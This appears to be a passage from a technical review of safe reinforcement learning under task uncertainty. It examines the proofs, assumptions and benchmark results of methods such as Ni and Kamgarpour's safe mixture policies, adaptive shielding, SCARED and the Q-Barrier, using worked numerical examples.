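These results show that ISDAC can enforce a speed limit while it works out what earns reward, but not whether beliefs about the task improve judgements of safety. Within each set, the tasks share the same robot and speed limit and differ only in reward. The true safety value therefore depends only on the robot's physical state, so a safety critic that ignored the context could in principle do just as well. ISDAC's advantage over PEARL-Lagrangian may come from its filter and its fallback. Li and colleagues do not report results for a version without the filter, or for one whose safety critics do not receive $\xi$.

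The test tasks were also the same as, or similar to, the training tasks. The first set has only two tasks, so training covers both. In the second, the test speeds come from the same range as the 100 training speeds. A stronger test would vary the location of the hazards or the robot's dynamics, so that the agent had to learn from its context which states were safe.

### When the belief is wrong

The theorems assume that the agent's beliefs are exact and that the prior matches the tasks it will meet. Even if both assumptions hold, the safety value is an average over tasks, so a value of 0.98 could mean a 2 percent risk in every task, or complete safety in 98 percent of tasks and certain failure in the others.

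A frozen policy's overall safety is the average of its probabilities of staying safe in each task. If the real distribution of tasks differs from the prior by a total variation distance of $\epsilon$, meaning that the prior misstates the probability of any set of tasks by at most $\epsilon$, this average can fall by at most $\epsilon$. Suppose an agent at the fork starts 99 percent sure that the hazard is on the left, when it is equally likely to be on either side. The agent goes right without inspecting and expects to be safe 99 percent of the time. The distance between the two distributions is 0.49, and the agent's actual chance of safety is $0.99 - 0.49 = 0.50$, the lowest value the bound allows.

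In *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) prove a looser bound for reward. Thompson sampling with the wrong prior can lose up to $2H^2\epsilon$ in total reward over $H$ steps, if mean rewards lie between 0 and 1. They note that a learner with enough time can recover from a poor prior as long as that prior gave the true task some probability. Recovery doesn't help an agent that must never enter an unsafe state, because its first mistake is already a failure. If the prior gave the true task zero probability, Bayes' rule can never raise that probability above zero, and the safety value provides no guarantee for that task.

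Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, measured the effect of such an error in an earlier method that also judges safety from the physical state and the belief. In their simulation, a car must avoid a person crossing the road without knowing whether the person is a pedestrian or a faster Segway rider. The method's safety guarantee requires that a type the car considers at least 20 percent likely could explain everything the person does. Across 1,000 trials that met this condition, the car never failed. When the person could act like types the car considered as little as 5 percent likely, it failed in 3.3 percent of trials. A policy that trusted the most likely type failed in 11 percent of trials under the first condition and 16.4 percent under the second. A policy that always guarded against both types never failed, but it took about 6.3 seconds to finish, compared with 4.7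 to 4.8 for the belief-based method.

A learned encoder can also discard information that matters for safety. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and trained a filter to lift the pan before the wax overheated. The filter failed in 17 of 20 trials with an ordinary colour camera, but never failed with an added infrared camera. The colour images contained little information about temperature, so the filter could not reliably detect the danger.

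Even when the observations contain the necessary information, the encoder may not keep it. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, point out that if an encoder gives a safe and an unsafe situation the same latent value, any filter that reads only that value must treat the same action alike in both. They group similar latent values and actions into cells and measure what share of all safe actions fall in cells that also contain an unsafe action. If this share is 30 percent, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse 30 percent of safe actions to block every unsafe action in the data. In a visual navigation task, the share was lower for an encoder trained only on safety labels than for one trained on both safety and the planner's objective. ISDAC's encoder is closer to the second kind, because it learns from both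 the reward and the safety critics.

Mootz and colleagues also set the filter's threshold using unsafe actions held out of training. With at least 19 such examples, they can limit the chance of accepting a new unsafe action to 5 percent, even if the safety critic is inaccurate. ISDAC's threshold is fixed at $1-\delta$ and has no measured error rate, but a similar procedure would give it one. The limit holds only if the new unsafe actions come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, which can be false in an out-of-distribution task.

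## Proved safety during adaptation and the assumptions it needs

Wendl and colleagues can prove that their agent explores safely because the designer gives it a cautious policy to start from. If an agent will face many related tasks, the designer can find such a policy during training by searching in simulation for one that is safe in all of them. The agent begins each new task with this policy, and the proof then has to cover its move to one that earns more reward.

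Early work on safe meta-learning, which uses many tasks to learn how to adapt safely to a new one, did not prove safety during adaptation to each new task. MESA (2021) used offline data from several environments to train a measure of risk, then adapted the measure to a new environment, but the evidence for it was experimental. Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024) gave the first proofs for this setting in *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They bound the constraint violation averaged over tasks, and their bound improves as the tasks become more alike, but safe tasks can offset an unsafe one in this average. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) note in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* that a 2024 method by Cho and Sun guarantees the safety of the adapted policy but does not address safe exploration during adaptation.

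### One safe policy and many candidates

Ni and Kamgarpour require every policy the agent runs in the new task to satisfy the constraint. They write the constraint as $V_c(\pi) \ge 0$, where $V_c$ is an expected discounted total and a positive value is a safety margin. For example, a policy with an expected cost of 2.8 and a budget of 3 has a constraint value of 0.2.

The training phase takes place in a simulator, where violations do no harm. It has three steps:

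1. Sample many tasks from the task distribution, and pick a smaller set so that nearly every sampled task is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one in the set.
2. For each task in the set, find a near-optimal policy. Store it with its reward and constraint value in that task.
3. Find one policy $\pi_s$ that satisfies the constraint with a margin of at least $\xi$ in every task in the set. Store its values in each task too.

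The distance between two tasks is the largest difference between them in any reward, constraint value, transition distribution or starting distribution. If two tasks are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, the value of any policy differs between them by at most $L\varepsilon$, where

$$L = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The safe policy therefore keeps a margin of at least $\xi - L\varepsilon$ in any new task that is close to a stored one.

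The third step is possible only if a suitable policy exists. Ni and Kamgarpour assume that a single policy satisfies the constraints of every task in the family with a margin of at least $\xi > 0$. They call this the simultaneous Slater condition, after Slater's condition in optimisation, which requires that some solution satisfies the constraints with some margin.

### Mixing in a candidate

In the new task, the agent mixes the safe policy with a stored candidate $\pi_l$. At the start of each episode it picks the candidate with probability $\alpha$ and the safe policy otherwise, and it follows its choice until the episode ends. The constraint value of the mixture is then a weighted average:

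$$V_c = (1-\alpha)\,V_c(\pi_s) + \alpha\,V_c(\pi_l).$$

Suppose the safe policy has a constraint value of 0.2 and the candidate has −0.6. If the candidate gets weight $\alpha$, the mixture satisfies the constraint when $0.2(1-\alpha) - 0.6\alpha \ge 0$, so $\alpha$ can be at most 0.25. With a budget of 3, the safe policy's expected cost would be 2.8 and the candidate's 3.6, and the mixture at $\alpha = 0.25$ would have an expected cost of exactly 3.

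At that weight, the agent runs an unsafe policy throughout one episode in four. The guarantee limits the expected cost of each episode, where the expectation includes the random choice of policy. It does not limit the cost of the episodes in which the agent picks the candidate.

The agent does not know a candidate's true constraint value, so it must raise the weight $\alpha$ cautiously. It starts with the candidate that has the highest stored reward and sets $\alpha$ to zero, so that only the safe policy runs. The stored values include a prediction of how the safe policy will perform if the new task resembles the candidate's own. If the results differ too much from this prediction, the agent discards the candidate without running it.

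If the results agree, the agent chooses the first positive weight as if the candidate were as unsafe as possible. Ignoring the small terms in $\varepsilon$, this weight is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{v_s}{v_s + 2/(1-\gamma)},$$

where $v_s$ is the predicted margin of the safe policy. With $v_s = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, it is about 1 percent. The agent runs this mixture, compares its average reward and constraint value with the predictions, and raises the weight again if they agree. Each later increase multiplies the odds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ by about 1.5. A candidate that keeps passing gets a weight above 50 percent after 12 of these increases and above 95 percent after 19.

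The agent discards an unsuitable candidate before its weight makes the mixture infeasible. Suppose a candidate's stored constraint value is 0, but its true value in the new task is −0.6. At a weight of $\alpha$, the predicted value of the mixture is $0.2(1-\alpha)$ and the true value is $0.2 - 0.8\alpha$. With high probability, the mixture can pass the test only if the true value is at least half the predicted one, which requires $\alpha \le 1/7$. The next weight is then at most 0.2, where the mixture's true value is still 0.04. The agent discards the candidate at that weight, before reaching the limit of 0.25. Ni and Kamgarpour prove by induction that this holds in general, because the increases are small enough that the next mixture stays feasible even with the worst candidate consistent with the results so far.

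An agent could also avoid running candidate policies whose safety is in doubt. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) describes a method that tests each candidate using only trajectories from the policy already in use. The method requires the current policy to try the relevant actions often enough. If that policy never turns left, its trajectories contain no direct evidence about a candidate that does.

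### How much experience the proof requires

Ni and Kamgarpour measure the variety of tasks with a covering number $C$. This is the smallest number of tasks such that a newly drawn task is close to at least one of them with probability $1-\delta$ or more. To find a policy whose reward is within about $\varepsilon$ of the best while exploring safely, their method needs

$$\tilde{O}\big(\xi^{-2}\,\varepsilon^{-2}\,(1-\gamma)^{-5}\,C\big)$$

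samples from the new task, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors and $C$ now counts tasks at the finer distance $\xi\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3$. Halving the safety margin at least quadruples the bound, and it can also raise $C$.

Without a training phase, the best comparable bound for an agent that learns a model of the new task contains $|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|$ instead of $C$, where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. On a 7 by 7 grid with four actions, that factor is 9,604. Training therefore helps if far fewer than $|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|$ tasks can represent the whole family.

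They also prove a matching lower bound. In their hard example, a branching path leads to many gates, and the tasks differ only in one transition probability behind one gate. An agent must sample behind many gates to identify its task. For this family of tasks, any algorithm that guarantees a near-optimal and feasible final policy needs at least as many samples as the upper bound, up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound applies even to algorithms that may explore unsafely, so staying safe during adaptation adds little to the number of samples needed in the worst case.

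The required number of safe-policy episodes can still be very large. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a safety margin of 0.2, $\delta = 0.001$ and ten million episodes in total, the pseudocode requires about two million episodes of the safe policy before the agent first mixes in a candidate at a weight of 1 percent. SCARED's training histories have 20 or 50 episodes. The constants in such proofs are usually pessimistic, but the two figures differ by several orders of magnitude.

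The theorem holds with probability at least $1 - 26\delta - 9\delta\ln C$, so setting $\delta$ to 0.05 gives no guarantee rather than a 95 percent one. If $C$ is 10, a 95 percent guarantee needs a $\delta$ of about 0.001. At that $\delta$, the stopping rule for the training phase would require more than 200 million simulated tasks, even if ten stored tasks were enough. The remaining 5 percent includes the chance that the new task is not close to any stored one, in which case the theorem does not guarantee safety even for the first policy.

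The theorem also has a strict closeness requirement, $(8L+18)\varepsilon \le \xi$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $L$ is 190, so a margin $\xi$ of 0.2 requires an $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.00013. Two tasks whose transition probabilities differ by a tenth of a percentage point would be too far apart.

Hidden hazards make this much worse. If 25 obstacles can lie anywhere among the 80 outer cells of Dark Room, there are about $3.6 \times 10^{20}$ layouts. Any two differ by a full unit of cost in at least one cell, so no layout is close to another, and the agent would need a stored policy for almost every one. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that training offers little benefit when tasks are spread evenly over many dimensions. An ICRL policy could instead learn a general way to search that works in layouts it has never seen, but their proof does not cover such a policy.

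### The gridworld test

Ni and Kamgarpour tested their method on a 7 by 7 grid with four possible moves. The agent has to reach a goal while limiting the time it spends in unsafe cells in the third and fifth columns. The tasks differ only in the noise level, which is the probability, between 0 and 0.5, that a random move replaces the intended one. The best route runs through the fourth column, between the unsafe cells, when the noise is low, and along the edge of the grid when it is high.

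They used the best policy at the highest noise level as the safe policy. They argue that any policy feasible at that level is also feasible with less noise. This is plausible for a route along the edge, but it doesn't hold in general, because a policy that heads for an unsafe cell reaches it more reliably with less noise.

The team drew ten test tasks with noise levels centred on 0.3 and compared the method with three others, including Xu and Zhu's. All four started from the same safe policy and met the constraint throughout. The new method lost about half as much reward during adaptation as the best of the others.

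The constraint in this test is fairly loose. Entering an unsafe cell costs 10, the discount factor is 0.9 and the limit on expected discounted cost is 1.5. A single entry after five steps has a discounted cost of 5.9, so the limit allows one such entry in about a quarter of episodes. The unsafe cells are also in the same places in every task, so the agent has to learn how reliably it moves but not where they are.

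### Adaptation without retraining

Ni and Kamgarpour's agent does not change any network weights when it enters a new task. It deletes candidates from a list and adjusts one mixture weight, following fixed rules based on its history. The stored policies and the rules together are therefore a fixed function of that history, much like a frozen ICRL policy.

Ni and Kamgarpour wrote their rules by hand, and their proof depends on the exact thresholds and step sizes. SCARED's network has to learn how to use the record. It might learn a similar rule, such as trying riskier behaviour only after cautious behaviour has gone as expected, but SCARED's training theorem does not establish this. A designer could combine the two approaches by running a frozen ICRL policy as a candidate in the mixture. The designer would then have to predict the policy's reward and cost in each stored task, and treat each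 of its multi-episode runs as one trial because its behaviour changes as its context grows.

### Safe updates when the task is known

Xu and Zhu take a different approach, in which the policy itself changes in the new task. Training produces a meta-policy that satisfies the constraints in every training task and is also a good starting point for further improvement. In a new task $\tau$, one adaptation step gives a new policy in closed form:

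$$\pi_\tau(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(f_\phi(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{\eta}\big[A_\tau(s,a) - \textstyle\sum_i u_i\,A_{c_i,\tau}(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

Here $f_\phi$ is the meta-policy's score for each action. The advantage $A_\tau$ is the extra reward expected from taking an action instead of following the current policy, and $A_{c_i,\tau}$ is the extra cost under constraint $i$. The multipliers $u_i$ set the weight of each kind of cost, and $\eta$ controls the step size.

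For example, suppose the meta-policy is equally likely to take either of two actions, and the first action's reward advantage is higher by 1 and its cost advantage is higher by 0.5. With $\eta = 1$ and a multiplier of 0, the new policy takes the first action 73 percent of the time. A multiplier of 2 lowers this to 50 percent, and a multiplier of 4 lowers it to 27 percent. An advantage includes the later consequences of an action, unlike the one-step cost that A-Lag uses.

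Xu and Zhu prove that if the starting policy satisfies the constraints and the step-size parameter is suitable, the new policy also satisfies the constraints and earns at least as much reward. The agent can then use the new policy as the starting point for another step, so every policy in the sequence is safe. They call this property anytime safety.

Their theorem also involves a trade-off between safety and reward. If the meta-policy satisfies the constraints strictly, so does the adapted policy, but the proof compares its reward only with that of the best policy under a tighter cost limit. If training lets the meta-policy exceed the limit slightly, the proof compares the adapted policy's reward with the true optimum, but that policy may also exceed the limit. Both the tightening and the possible violation are proportional to $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 360 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 39,600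 for $\gamma = 0.99$. They also depend on the task distribution and on how large the cost advantages can be.

Xu and Zhu report up to 70 percent faster training and 50 percent faster testing than earlier safe meta-learning methods. Their experiments cover running robots and collision avoidance. For two environments, they plot the highest cost among all test tasks at each adaptation step. This is stricter than plotting the average because one unsafe task is enough to raise it.

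The main limitation in an unfamiliar task is that the update needs that task's advantages. Ni and Kamgarpour point out that the guarantee assumes the test task is known. An agent at an unfamiliar fork would have to estimate the advantages, and an error could make the update favour the dangerous side. The theorem therefore shows how to improve a policy safely once the agent has the information it needs about the task, but not how the agent can obtain that information safely.

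### Learning the dynamics while a shield is running

Sometimes an agent can see the hazards but does not know how its body will respond. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) studies robots whose mass, friction and other physical parameters change from episode to episode. The paper's shield infers the dynamics from recent movements and allows for errors in its predictions.

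The inference uses a function encoder, a set of frozen networks $g_1,\dots,g_k$ that serve as building blocks for a dynamics model. The predicted next state is

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t,a_t).$$

Only the coefficients $b_i$ change in a new episode, and the agent estimates them by least squares. In the simplest case, a trolley moves by $b$ times the force of each push. If pushes of 1 and 2 move it by 1.5 and 3.1, the least-squares estimate of $b$ is 1.54. The policy also receives the coefficients as input, so it can adapt to the dynamics without changing its weights.

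The shield first checks whether the robot is so far from every hazard that no single action could reach one. If so, the policy acts freely. Otherwise the shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts the next state for each, and accepts an action only if

$$\text{predicted distance to the nearest obstacle} \;>\; d + 2\Gamma_t,$$

where $d$ is the unsafe distance and $\Gamma_t$ is a bound on the prediction error. The factor of 2 allows for errors in the predicted positions of both the robot and the obstacle. With an unsafe distance of 0.2 and an error bound of 0.03, the predicted distance must exceed 0.26. The shield chooses at random among the accepted actions with the most clearance. If it accepts none, it takes the sampled action with the largest predicted distance.

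The error bound comes from conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a limit on the next one. In the basic form of this method, the shield would sort the past errors and use one of the largest as the bound. With 100 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 2 percent, it would use the 99th smallest. If the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, it falls within this bound at least 98 percent of the time. If the robot moves onto a surface where its predictions are poor, the errors grow and the shield keeps a greater distance.

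The equal-ranking assumption usually fails for a moving robot, because its later states depend on its earlier actions. Kwon and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version that adjusts the bound as new errors arrive. This version needs data from the current episode, so the shield has no conformal margin for the first 100 steps, when the agent is only collecting errors and has the least information about the dynamics.

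### The guarantee on the rate of unsafe steps

Let $\delta$ be the permitted failure rate of the error bound, and let $\bar\epsilon$ be the long-run share of steps at which the shield has no acceptable action. Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta).$$

In the proof, a step counts as potentially unsafe if the prediction error exceeds its bound or no acceptable action exists. With $\delta = 0.02$ and $\bar\epsilon = 0.05$, the limit on unsafe steps is 6.9 percent, or 69 in 1,000. Even if an acceptable action always exists, the limit is 20 in 1,000.

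The theorem assumes that the error bound holds at the stated rate and that the shield samples enough actions to find an acceptable one whenever one exists. It also assumes that unsafe states are those within a known distance of obstacles the robot can sense. The shield therefore could not protect an agent from the invisible obstacles in the hazardous Dark Room, however well it learned the dynamics.

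The theorem does not restrict $\bar\epsilon$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The shield normally looks only one or two steps ahead, so it may let the robot reach states with no acceptable action. The theorem still holds in that case, but $\bar\epsilon$ rises and the limit becomes weaker. A long-run average also gives no weight to the first 100 steps, although they make up a tenth of a 1,000-step episode.

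### Results with changing physics

Kwon and colleagues tested two simulated robots, a point and a car, on four navigation tasks each. In training, they scaled gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by factors between 0.3 and 1.7. For the out-of-distribution tests, they used factors of 0.15 to 0.3 and 1.7 to 2.5 and added obstacles. The competing methods received the true parameters as input, while the adaptive method had to infer them.

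The full method combines the shield with an extra training term that discourages actions with high predicted costs. In the out-of-distribution tests, Kwon and colleagues found that it was consistently one of the best methods at combining high return with low cost. Two of the other methods also kept costs low, but their returns were much lower.

Kwon and colleagues' detailed results under the training conditions are less consistent. They tested the full method with 5, 10, 20 and 50 sampled actions in each of the eight robot tasks. It took unsafe steps at a lower rate than the base algorithm in 19 of the 32 comparisons. With 50 samples it was safer in seven of the eight tasks, but with 20 in only two. Its rates of unsafe steps ranged from 0.5 to 2.65 percent, although the cost limit in training was zero. Each result comes from three training runs, so some of these differences may be due to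 chance. They attribute the lack of a pattern to random sampling and to large prediction errors, which can make the safety scores misleading.

The extra training term accounts for much of the improvement in some cases. With a different base algorithm, the point robot spent 13.4 percent of its steps in unsafe states in a circle-following task. The training term alone reduced this to 2.15 percent, and adding the shield gave between 2.03 and 4.25 percent. The shield helped more for the car in the same task. The car's rate was 2.57 percent with the base algorithm, 1.74 percent with the training term alone, and between 0.93 and 1.49 percent with the full method.

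When they also replaced the function encoder with a transformer that summarised 100 recent samples in a few numbers, the shield had more violations and earned less reward. The function encoder predicted unfamiliar dynamics almost as accurately as models that received the true parameters. This suggests that how a frozen system summarises its record can greatly affect safety, although they describe the transformer as a naive baseline.

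### When one policy can be safe in every task

The simultaneous Slater condition is easy to meet if the agent can stop safely, because a policy that always waits has a margin equal to the whole budget. In Ni and Kamgarpour's method, however, the results of waiting would match the predictions for every candidate, so the agent could not discard any candidates until it started to run them. A safe policy that moves around a little would be more informative, but its margin might be smaller.

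The condition fails if the budget is zero, even when waiting is perfectly safe. Costs cannot be negative, so no policy can have an expected cost below a zero budget by a positive margin. An expected count of zero unsafe states is the same as state-wise safety, so Ni and Kamgarpour's theorem cannot cover state-wise safety in this form.

If the agent can't stop, there may be no single policy that is safe in every task. Take the fork again, where the hazard is on the left in one task and on the right in the other, and the agent must choose a side. A policy that goes left with probability $p$ has an expected cost of $p$ in the first task and $1-p$ in the second. The larger of the two is smallest at $p = 1/2$, where both are 0.5. With a budget of 0.6 this policy has a margin of 0.1, but with a budget of 0.4 no policy is safe in both tasks, even though each task has a policy with no cost. An aircraft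 in flight or a car at speed can be in a similar position if the right action depends on something the controller has not yet observed.

Better information or a narrower set of tasks can restore the condition. *SPiDR* (2025) describes a method that trains a single policy in simulation and adds a penalty where the simulator is uncertain. Any policy that meets the penalised constraint is provably safe in the real environment, but the theorem assumes that such a policy exists. If none does, the designer has to improve the simulator or let the agent learn safely online. The penalty can also keep the agent away from places that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

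The table compares these guarantees with those of the methods in earlier sections.

| Method | What the proof guarantees | Main assumptions | What changes in a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and Kamgarpour | With high probability, the expected cost of every episode is within budget | One policy has a positive margin in all tasks; the new task comes from the training distribution | The list of candidates and the mixture weight |
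| Xu and Zhu | Every adapted policy has an expected cost within budget | The meta-policy is safe in all tasks; the new task is known | The policy, through closed-form updates |
| Khattar and colleagues | A bound on violations averaged over tasks | The bound is useful only if the tasks are similar | The policy, through learning in each task |
| Adaptive shielding by Kwon and colleagues | A bound on the long-run share of unsafe steps | Calibrated prediction errors; hazards the robot can sense | The dynamics coefficients and the error margin |
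| SCARED | A fixed point of training keeps each episode's expected cost within budget in the training tasks | No duality gap for the converse; training reaches a fixed point | The context and the remaining budget |
| Q-Barrier | An episode's cost is at most the initial prediction plus accumulated errors | Bounded errors in the latent model | The context, the remaining budget and the action probabilities |
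| Belief-based safety by Li and colleagues | The exact value function gives the probability of never entering an unsafe state | Exact beliefs and a correct prior | The belief about the task |

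## Benchmark comparisons on new tasks

SCARED's theorem applies only to its training tasks, and the Q-Barrier's bound depends on errors that nobody knows before the agent acts. Only experiments can show whether either method keeps costs low in a new task. Moeini and colleagues built a benchmark of five simulated tasks to test SCARED, and Kwon and colleagues reused it for the Q-Barrier.

### The five tasks

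SafeDarkRoom is a version of Dark Room with hazards. The agent senses only its own position and must avoid about 25 hidden obstacles. Reaching the hidden goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

SafeDarkMujoco uses the same search problem with two simulated robots, Point and Car, which move continuously instead of from cell to cell. The robots sense their own position, orientation, velocity and acceleration. Moeini and colleagues removed their usual range sensor, so a robot discovers a hazard or the goal only by reaching it.

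SafeVelocity uses two running robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. Each task has a hidden speed limit, and the robot incurs a cost when it runs faster. Because faster running earns more reward, the best policy finds the limit and stays close to it.

Kwon and colleagues kept the tasks but changed some settings. The table lists the SCARED study's value first where the two differ.

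| | SafeDarkRoom | Point and Car | HalfCheetah and Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden from the agent | Goal and obstacles | Goal and obstacles | Speed limit |
| Episodes per task | 50 | 20, then 15 | 20, then 10 |
| Most steps per episode | 30 | 75 | 75, then 200 |
| Budgets tested | 1 to 10, then 1 to 15 | 10 to 50 | 0 to 5 |
| Speed limit, as a multiple of the default | – | – | 0.5 to 1.0, then 0.5 to 2.0 |

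The two studies also set different constraints. SCARED must meet the budget in expectation in every episode, while the Q-Barrier must meet it only on average over the episodes. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable, and the useful comparisons are within each study.

In the three search tasks, an episode's return is either 0 or 1, so the average return is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal. Reaching the goal also ends the episode, which prevents further cost. An agent that remembers where the goal is will therefore tend to have lower costs even if it learns nothing about the obstacles. In the running tasks, increasing reward also tends to increase cost, so it is harder to improve both.

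### How new the test tasks are

Tests of ICRL usually hold out some goals. For example, *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) trains on 80 of the 100 goals in a 10 by 10 room and tests on the other 20. If the split is random, a held-out goal away from the walls has on average about three training goals among its four neighbours, and the chance that it has none is about one in a thousand. Moeini and colleagues object that a policy can solve such tasks by interpolating. They give the example of a chessboard with training goals on the black squares and test goals on the white ones.

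They therefore changed where goals and obstacles tend to lie. If $d(x,c)$ is the distance of a cell $x$ from the centre $c$, an obstacle's position has the probabilities

$$P_{\text{train}}(x) \propto e^{-\alpha\, d(x,c)}, \qquad P_{\text{test}}(x) \propto e^{\alpha\, d(x,c)},$$

and the goal follows the same pattern. Training layouts concentrate goals and obstacles near the centre, and test layouts concentrate them near the edge.

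To show that this shift is severe, they prove that the total variation distance between the two distributions approaches 1, its maximum, as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. In that limit, every training obstacle would be on the centre cell, where the agent starts, and every test obstacle would be in one of the four corners. The experiments use $\alpha = 0.5$, which is far from the limit.

The distance at $\alpha = 0.5$ is easy to compute for a single obstacle. Over the 81 cells, $e^{-0.5d}$ sums to 18.10 and $e^{0.5d}$ to 538.62. Training gives a higher probability than testing to the 37 cells nearest the centre, and a lower one to the other 44. The total variation distance is the difference between the two distributions' probabilities for those 37 cells:

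$$\frac{13.00}{18.10} - \frac{124.31}{538.62} = 0.718 - 0.231 = 0.487.$$

Someone shown the position of one obstacle could guess whether it came from a training or a test layout with at most 74 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

Whole layouts differ much more than single obstacles do. If the 25 obstacles are independent draws, the total variation distance between the two distributions of layouts is at least 0.99. A standard bound says this distance is at least 1 minus the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the square root of the product of the two probabilities. That sum is 0.820 for one obstacle and $0.820^{25}$, or about 0.007, for 25. A complete map would therefore almost always be enough to identify the kind of layout, but the agent discovers one cell at a time and never sees a complete map.

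The next table shows what the shift means for an agent that starts at the centre, again assuming independent draws.

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance of an obstacle or goal from the centre | 2.6 cells | 4.1 cells |
| Chance that the goal is among the 37 central cells | 72% | 23% |
| Chance that a given cell next to the start is hazardous | 57% | 7% |
| Chance that a given corner is hazardous | 8% | 55% |

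The test layouts are therefore safer than the training layouts for the first few steps. The danger comes later, when the agent searches the outer cells, where the goal usually is. A low cost early in a test episode may be due as much to the clear centre as to the agent's caution.

Training also partly covers the outer region, since 28 percent of training goals lie there. A million training steps contain at least 667 tasks of 1,500 steps, and in about 190 of those the goal would be outside the central 37 cells. The test is clearly harder than one with randomly held-out goals, but most of its situations were uncommon in training rather than absent.

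The SCARED paper does not make clear which distance formula generated the layouts. Its main text uses Euclidean distance, while its proof uses squared Euclidean distance. With squared distances and $\alpha = 0.5$, the total variation distance for one obstacle would be 0.999, and a single test obstacle would land in a corner 94 percent of the time. The shift would then be nearly as extreme as the proposition suggests.

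The running tasks are an easier test. Only one number changes between tasks, and its test values come from the same range as its training values. In a later version of the benchmark by Kwon and colleagues, for instance, 64 training limits cover multiples from 0.5 to 2.0, so neighbouring limits are about 0.02 apart on average. A single cost is also far more informative in the running tasks. If a robot speeds up gradually, its first cost shows roughly where the limit is, whereas an agent that hits one obstacle in SafeDarkRoom still has to find the others. Moeini and colleagues accordingly call the running tasks unseen but in-distribution, and only the search tasks out-of-distribution.

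### SCARED and its competitors

Moeini and colleagues compared SCARED with three other methods. Safe AD, like SCARED, keeps its weights frozen. MAML with a penalty and Xu and Zhu's SafeMeta change their weights in each new task. MAML learns starting weights that a few gradient steps can adapt to a new task, and the penalty subtracts cost from the reward. Neither MAML nor SafeMeta keeps a record of earlier episodes, so anything they learn about a layout has to be stored in their weights.

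SCARED was the only method whose return rose and whose cost fell over the episodes in all five environments. The study shows this in graphs and gives no table of scores. Safe AD also improved on both measures in SafeDarkRoom, but more slowly. With Point and Car it learned to reach the goal more often, but its cost did not fall. With Ant it got worse on both measures as its context grew. MAML with a penalty did not achieve both safety and a high return in any environment. SafeMeta earned higher returns than MAML in the running tasks, but its weight updates did not reduce its violations.

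The team then tested 100 different budgets in each environment. SCARED's total return rose with the budget in every environment, as would be expected if the policy explores more boldly when the budget is larger. The returns of SafeMeta and MAML did not depend on the budget, and Safe AD's response to it was inconsistent.

Part of Safe AD's inconsistency may come from the desired returns it was given. Safe AD needs a desired return as well as a budget, and Moeini and colleagues set the desired return to the budget divided by the maximum budget, with a floor of 0.1. In SafeDarkRoom, a budget of 3 out of 10 gave a desired return of 0.3. But episodes there return either 0 or 1, so the training data contained only those two return labels, and the budget sweep tested Safe AD partly on inputs it had never seen.

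The most informative safety measurement in this study is the highest cost of any episode in a run, which is a stricter check than an average over episodes. Moeini and colleagues report that SCARED's highest cost followed the budget closely and that nearly all episodes stayed within it. However, the plotted values are averages over many test tasks. With a budget of 10, an average highest cost of 9 could mean 9 in every task, or 5 in nine tasks out of ten and 45 in the tenth.

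SCARED also seems to need less data and a smaller network than Safe AD. In SafeDarkRoom, Moeini and colleagues count about 1 million environment steps for SCARED and about 4 million for Safe AD, including the steps PPO-Lagrangian took to produce the logs. Those logs were hard to replace because noise-based data, which is easier to produce, failed on the test layouts. SCARED's network has about 6 million parameters and Safe AD's has about 25 million. In separate tests, network size strongly affected Safe AD's performance and hardly affected SCARED's, so the larger network didn't put Safe AD at a disadvantage. Each method also had the context length that suited it, which was short for Safe AD and long for SCARED.

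The figure of 1 million steps is hard to reconcile with the Q-Barrier study. Kwon and colleagues report keeping SCARED's original training length, which in SafeDarkRoom was 3,000 rounds, each with 1,500 steps per training environment. That is at least 4.5 million steps, slightly more than Safe AD's total. SCARED may have converged long before the end, but the published descriptions leave it uncertain whether it needs less data than Safe AD. The size comparison with SafeMeta is also inconsistent. Moeini and colleagues describe SafeMeta's networks, with 205,510 parameters, as comparable in size to SCARED's, which have 29 times as many, at 6 million.

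### Adding the Q-Barrier

Kwon and colleagues used SCARED as the base policy for their shield and tested both on 100 tasks per environment. Their system also trains its encoder with additional losses, so the difference in results reflects both a better representation and the shield's effect at run time.

The next table gives the average cost per episode and, from a separate analysis, the changes averaged over all the budgets tested.

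| Task | Cost: SCARED | Cost: Q-Barrier | Total return, all budgets | Average cost, all budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 1.66 | 0.87 | +54.4% | −44.1% |
| Point | 4.0 (from episode 3) | 2.99 (from episode 3) | +36.3% | −2.1% |
| Car | 2.95 (from episode 2) | 2.37 (from episode 2) | +10.1% | −1.0% |
| HalfCheetah | 1.84 | 0.35 | −39.1% | −81.3% |
| Ant | 1.34 | 0.34 | +31.0% | −74.2% |

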